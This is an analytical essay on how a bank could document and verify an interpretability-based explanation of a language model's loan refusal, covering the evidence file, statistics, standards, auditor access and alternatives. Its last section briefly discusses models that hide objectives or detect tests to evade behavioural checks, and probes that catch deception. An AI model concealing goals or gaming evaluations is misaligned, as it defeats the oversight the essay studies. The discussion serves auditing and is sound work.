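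Take an invented case, in which all the figures are hypothetical. A self-employed applicant's monthly income ranged from €1,400 to €3,900 over six months. The bank's language model read her account statements and recommended refusal, and the bank says that irregular income was the main reason. The bank runs an open model on its own computers, so it has access to the weights and activations. A credible file would have ten parts, in this order:

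| Part of the file | Can current practice supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. A claim fixed before the tests | Yes, at almost no cost |
| 2. The exact versions of the model, dictionary and prompt | Yes if the bank runs the model, usually not if a vendor does |
| 3. The share of the influence that the graph leaves unexplained | Yes, for one output token at a time |
| 4. A comparison with partly random dictionaries | Yes for SAEs, but not yet established for transcoders |
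| 5. Attempts to refute the labels | Yes, for the few dozen features that matter most |
| 6. Interventions in the original model, with predicted effects | Yes on short prompts, but little evidence for texts as long as a loan file |
| 7. Repeats with reworded files and separately trained dictionaries | Yes on small models, at great expense on large ones |
| 8. Error rates on models whose mechanism researchers know | Hardly, because the known mechanisms are mostly toy examples |
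| 9. A rerun by an outside party | Yes for open models, otherwise only if the developer cooperates |
| 10. A plain statement that claims no more than the tests support | Yes, once the other parts exist |

### Fixing the claim and the materials

"Irregular income was the main reason" combines three claims: that certain features responded to the irregularity of the applicant's income, that these features made refusal more likely, and that no other reason had a larger effect. The third is the hardest to prove. The file should list the other possible reasons, such as existing debts or an overdraft in March, and the results that would refute the bank's claim.

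The bank can't write all this beforehand, because it needs a first graph to find the relevant features. It can explore first, file the claim and predictions with the authority, and only then run the interventions. Mahale (2026) took a similar precaution in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of interpretability evidence. Before the main experiment, Mahale fixed a timestamped analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

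The bank should also list the assumptions behind its causal claims, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) urges researchers to do. For an attribution graph, one assumption is that the attention patterns stay fixed.

The bank can record versions by storing a hash of the model and the dictionary. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. The authority can then check that it is testing the same model. A bank that uses a vendor's model usually can't provide this. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company in that position typically has the logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but not the model's weights or training data.

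### Looking for reasons to doubt the graph

Suppose the graph for "refuse" has a replacement score of 0.55, so 45% of the influence on the output can't be traced back to the prompt. Paths through the irregular-income features carry 25% of the influence, paths through debt features 12%, and other paths 18%. Irregular income is the largest reason identified in the graph, but the unexplained share is almost twice as large and could contain a more important reason.

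To compare the trained dictionary with random ones, the bank can use the partly random versions that Korznikov and colleagues offer as a reusable protocol. If one of these also produced a convincing "irregular income" feature that did equally well in interventions, the trained dictionary's success would be much less impressive. The interventions would still show that the feature's direction affects the refusal, but not that the dictionary had found a unit the model uses.

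The bank should also test the label against another explanation. Self-employed people often receive many small payments, so the feature might respond to the number of deposits instead of the variation in income. The bank could check this with 30 files in which a varying income arrives once a month and 30 files with a steady salary and many small refunds. If the feature is active on 27 of the first group and 4 of the second, the results mostly support the label, and the bank should report all seven errors, three in the first group and four in the second.

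The three files on which the feature stayed off deserve particular attention. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists common pitfalls in interpretability studies and ways to check for them. For sparse features, it recommends measuring how often a feature misses its concept and using interventions to rule out absorption.

### What 40 hits out of 50 show

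Suppose the bank predicted 50 intervention effects and 40 of them occurred, a hit rate of 80%. If the tests are independent and representative of the interventions the bank could have tried, the 95% confidence interval is about 67–89%.

The bank can say that its account correctly predicted most of the effects it tested, but the strength of this evidence depends on how easy the predictions were. If each one only stated a direction, such as "the refusal becomes less likely", guessing would get about 25 right. The bank should therefore repeat the tests with random features of similar strength and report that hit rate as well.

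The result doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that irregular income was the main reason. It also doesn't mean that irregular income accounted for 80% of the decision, or that 80% of the bank's applicants receive the right reason.

The interval is too narrow if the tests overlap. If the bank tested ten groups of features at five strengths each, each group's results would probably be similar across strengths, and the evidence would be closer to ten tests than to 50. Eight hits out of ten would give an interval of about 49–94%.

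It also matters which predictions failed. These two files have the same hit rate:

| Prediction | Tests | Hits in file A | Hits in file B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing features for varying deposits weakens "irregular income" | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Suppressing "irregular income" weakens "high risk" | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Suppressing "irregular income" makes refusal less likely | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 40 |

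File A supports the claim that the irregular-income features contributed to the refusal. File B doesn't, because its predictions about the refusal itself mostly failed. File B's high total comes from predictions about how features affect each other, and the method partly builds in those effects where a direct arrow connects two features. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate hit rate for each link in the explanation.

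Even file A doesn't show that irregular income was the *main* reason. For that, the bank has to test the rivals too, and the simplest way is to change the facts and rerun the model:

| Version of the applicant's file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Same total income, in equal monthly amounts | 35 |
| Existing debts halved | 74 |
| March overdraft removed | 81 |

Changing the income pattern had by far the largest effect of the three changes. This result supports the bank's reason better than the 40 hits do. The features support the additional claim that the model represented the varying deposits as irregular income while computing the refusal.

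### Whether another analyst would give the same reason

The bank's analyst made many choices, and another analyst might have made different but equally reasonable ones. Mahale measured how much such choices can matter when someone turns interpretability results into a statement for a regulator. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the simple task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

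Mahale varied seven choices, including the method for finding a circuit and the measure of how well the circuit works, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread.

Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour came from a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it came from a small circuit in the late layers. The choice of measure had the most influence, but making everyone use the same one only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Among circuits of the same size, statements that named only the layers differed 27.1% of the time, compared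 with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits contained some information, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

An applicant doesn't care which layers were responsible. But even the simplest statement designed for an affected person differed in 39.5% of pairs, although it had only two possible versions.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file. The filer lists all the defensible ways of doing the analysis, runs them, and calculates

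π* = analyses that support the most common claim / all analyses that produce a claim

A regulator that tolerates 20% disagreement would require π* to be at least 0.80. No version of the statement reached this level.

The rule is useful because the regulator only has to decide how much disagreement to accept, not which analysis is correct. But the bank writes the list of analyses and could pad it. If 6 of 10 analyses support the bank's reason, π* is 0.60. Adding ten slight variations of those six would raise it to 16 out of 20, or 0.80. The regulator should therefore choose the list, or at least approve it before the bank runs any analyses.

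These results come from one small model and one task, and they concern circuits made of the model's own components, not SAE features. We can't infer from them how often two analyses of a loan refusal would disagree. But they do show that an authority can measure this and shouldn't assume disagreement is rare. The measurement needs to include several dictionaries, because dictionaries that perform similarly can still contain different features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns.

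### How often the whole procedure is wrong

All the analysts could agree and still be wrong, for example if their dictionaries all use the same kind of sparsity penalty and miss the same step. To find out how often the procedure gives a wrong reason, it has to be tested on models whose reasons are already known, much as a laboratory checks a blood test on samples of known composition.

The largest scientific gap in the file is the lack of an error rate for explanations of long answers by large models. Researchers have used artificial activations with planted features and small networks with hand-set weights, but neither provides that rate.

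One way to get closer would be to train copies of the bank's model to refuse for a chosen reason, such as income that varies by more than a third. An analyst who didn't know the reason would then try to find it. Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective followed the same idea but used only one model, and this test would need many. Even if the analyst got 20 out of 20 right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A reason deliberately trained into a model may also be easier to find than one the model learned by itself.

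### The statement in plain words

With file A and the reruns, the bank could write to the applicant:

"The model recommended refusal. Of the three facts we tested, the variation in your monthly income had the largest effect. When we changed the file to show the same total income in equal monthly amounts, the model recommended refusal in 35 of 100 runs instead of 90."

The authority's version should add that tests inside the model support the claim that it uses an intermediate step about irregular income, that 10 of the 50 predictions failed, and that 45% of the influence on the refusal has not been traced. It should also include the results with random features and other dictionaries.

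The bank can't say that irregular income was the only reason, that nationality played no part, or that the model treats other self-employed people in the same way, because it didn't test any of these claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. The bank's three claims would be fragile even if they were true. Nationality may have played no part in this refusal, for example, but the file contains no evidence of that.

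### Standards and thresholds

None of the rules that apply to the bank specifies whether 80% is enough. If an authority required the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 80%, a result of 45 out of 50 would narrowly fail, at about 79%, while 90 out of 100 would pass, at about 83%. The authority would also have to decide whether the requirement applies to each link or only to the total, because a total can hide a failed link, as it does in file B.

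Technical standards would be the natural place to settle such details, but the European ones are late. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed AI drafts so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Some countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities and assessment bodies that would enforce the rules.

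The first standard to receive official recognition under the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard can help ensure that a provider keeps proper records, but it doesn't establish that an explanation of a decision is true.

The draft closest to the bank's problem is prEN 18229-2, on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as concepts, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), that draft and a framework for assessing whether AI systems conform to the rules were both still under development in July 2026.

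Whoever writes these standards will have a lot of influence over what counts as adequate evidence. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to develop the standards more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, was published in September 2025. It covers approaches and methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups (ISO, 2025), as well as methods for evaluating explanations (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025*, 2025). This could help the bank choose its tests, but a description of methods does not provide a pass mark for a feature-based explanation.

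In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI. One is that an explanation should correctly reflect why or how the system produced its output. This is very close to what the bank has to prove, but NIST set no numerical threshold for it.

### Access and qualified reviewers

To repeat the tests, an outside expert needs the model's weights or activations, the feature dictionary, and enough computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls outside access to the internals of leading models "currently highly limited" and says that third-party access in general depends on the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also reports that companies are reluctant to grant access, and that data and computing power determine how much auditors can test and how confident they can be in their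 findings. An expert who receives the weights but not the dictionary would have to train a new one, which is expensive for a large model.

The developer might not have to hand over the weights, because an expert could send interventions to a computer the developer controls and receive only the results. But the authority would need some assurance that this computer runs the same model the bank uses, which is one reason to record the hash.

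Finding reviewers could be just as difficult. Lan and colleagues point out that interpretability research has no standard system for auditing experiments and much of the knowledge is scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private correspondence. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because they used different methods. An official without specialist training could hardly have resolved the contradiction by reading the first two papers.

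Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers collect replications, failed experiments and criticism, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Biology offers a precedent in its minimum reporting requirements for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. They warn against treating such guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct, and they don't want anyone to rely on an audit system before it has been tested in practice. Existing certification doesn't cover this kind of check. For example, Portail Qualité lists an international standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, but auditing a company's management is very different from checking a feature label.

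### Can the bank be trusted to explain itself?

Even a complete file comes from a party with an interest in the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this interest makes after-the-fact explanations unsuitable for disputes such as a refused loan. A bank facing a complaint wants an explanation that nobody can contest, rather than the most informative one, which a developer would want when debugging a model.

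The bank can also choose among many explanations. Bordt and colleagues found that four standard methods disagreed about which facts mattered most to the same prediction about the same person. On a German credit dataset with 20 attributes, they found more than 100 different explanations per person of the form "the result would have been different if". In another test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a case on which they agreed. According to the paper, complicated models generally have no unique true reason for a decision. An examiner who can query the system should therefore ignore the bank's explanations and test the system directly.

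The experiments used methods that estimate how much each column in a table contributed to a model's prediction, without looking at the model's internal steps. Defenders of features can reply that their explanations make predictions about those steps, which interventions can prove wrong. In file B, the bank's own tests don't support irregular income as the explanation, though the bank might prefer it.

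This reply is good but incomplete, because a feature analysis also gives the bank new choices, including the dictionary, the grouping of features and the amount of pruning. The best protection is to let the authority make as many of these choices as possible and to require the bank to deposit its predictions before testing. This goes partway towards what Bordt and colleagues recommend, since the examiner would design much of the test.

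### Could the bank use a simpler model?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would prefer a model that doesn't need such a file. If an explanation method is right 90% of the time, nobody knows which 10% of its explanations are wrong. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the calculation that produces the decision.

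Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from a county in Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain important decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task.

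Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data that already come in meaningful columns, so it may apply less well to the bank's model, which reads six months of statements. But Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the data included free-text repair tickets. The team's most accurate models were simple ones, built on meaningful variables it had constructed from the messy data.

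A bank could do something similar. A language model could extract the monthly income, debts and missed payments from the statements, and an ordinary scorecard could then make the recommendation. The applicant could check the extracted figures against her own records, and the bank could derive the reasons for a refusal from her points on the scorecard. The language model could still misread the statements, and the scorecard might not include a relevant factor. But a bank that hasn't tried this has a weak case for using a less transparent system. The approach is less promising for tasks such as interpreting an unusual contract, where nobody can list the relevant factors in advance.

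### Testing behaviour or looking inside

Others would keep the language model but judge it by its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to set limits on bias and check robustness. On that view, a supervisor who suspects discrimination can compare recommendations across many test applications without a feature dictionary.

This seems right for most questions about lending, although the tests can miss patterns nobody thought to look for. The model would be less likely to detect the tests if they used real past applications with one fact changed, instead of invented ones.

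In the same paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't establish the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model that never had one. They think that internal evidence is necessary for such claims but not yet mature enough to support them by itself. They propose starting with the voluntary access that some outside evaluators already have before a model's release. Developers would add three kinds of internal evidence: linear probes, comparisons of the model before and after training, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see what changes. As an encouraging example, they cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

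None of these three methods requires a feature dictionary, so regulators may find internal evidence useful well before they can rely on feature-based explanations. A dictionary might still be better for finding a reason nobody had thought of, because an analyst would have no examples of it to train a probe on.
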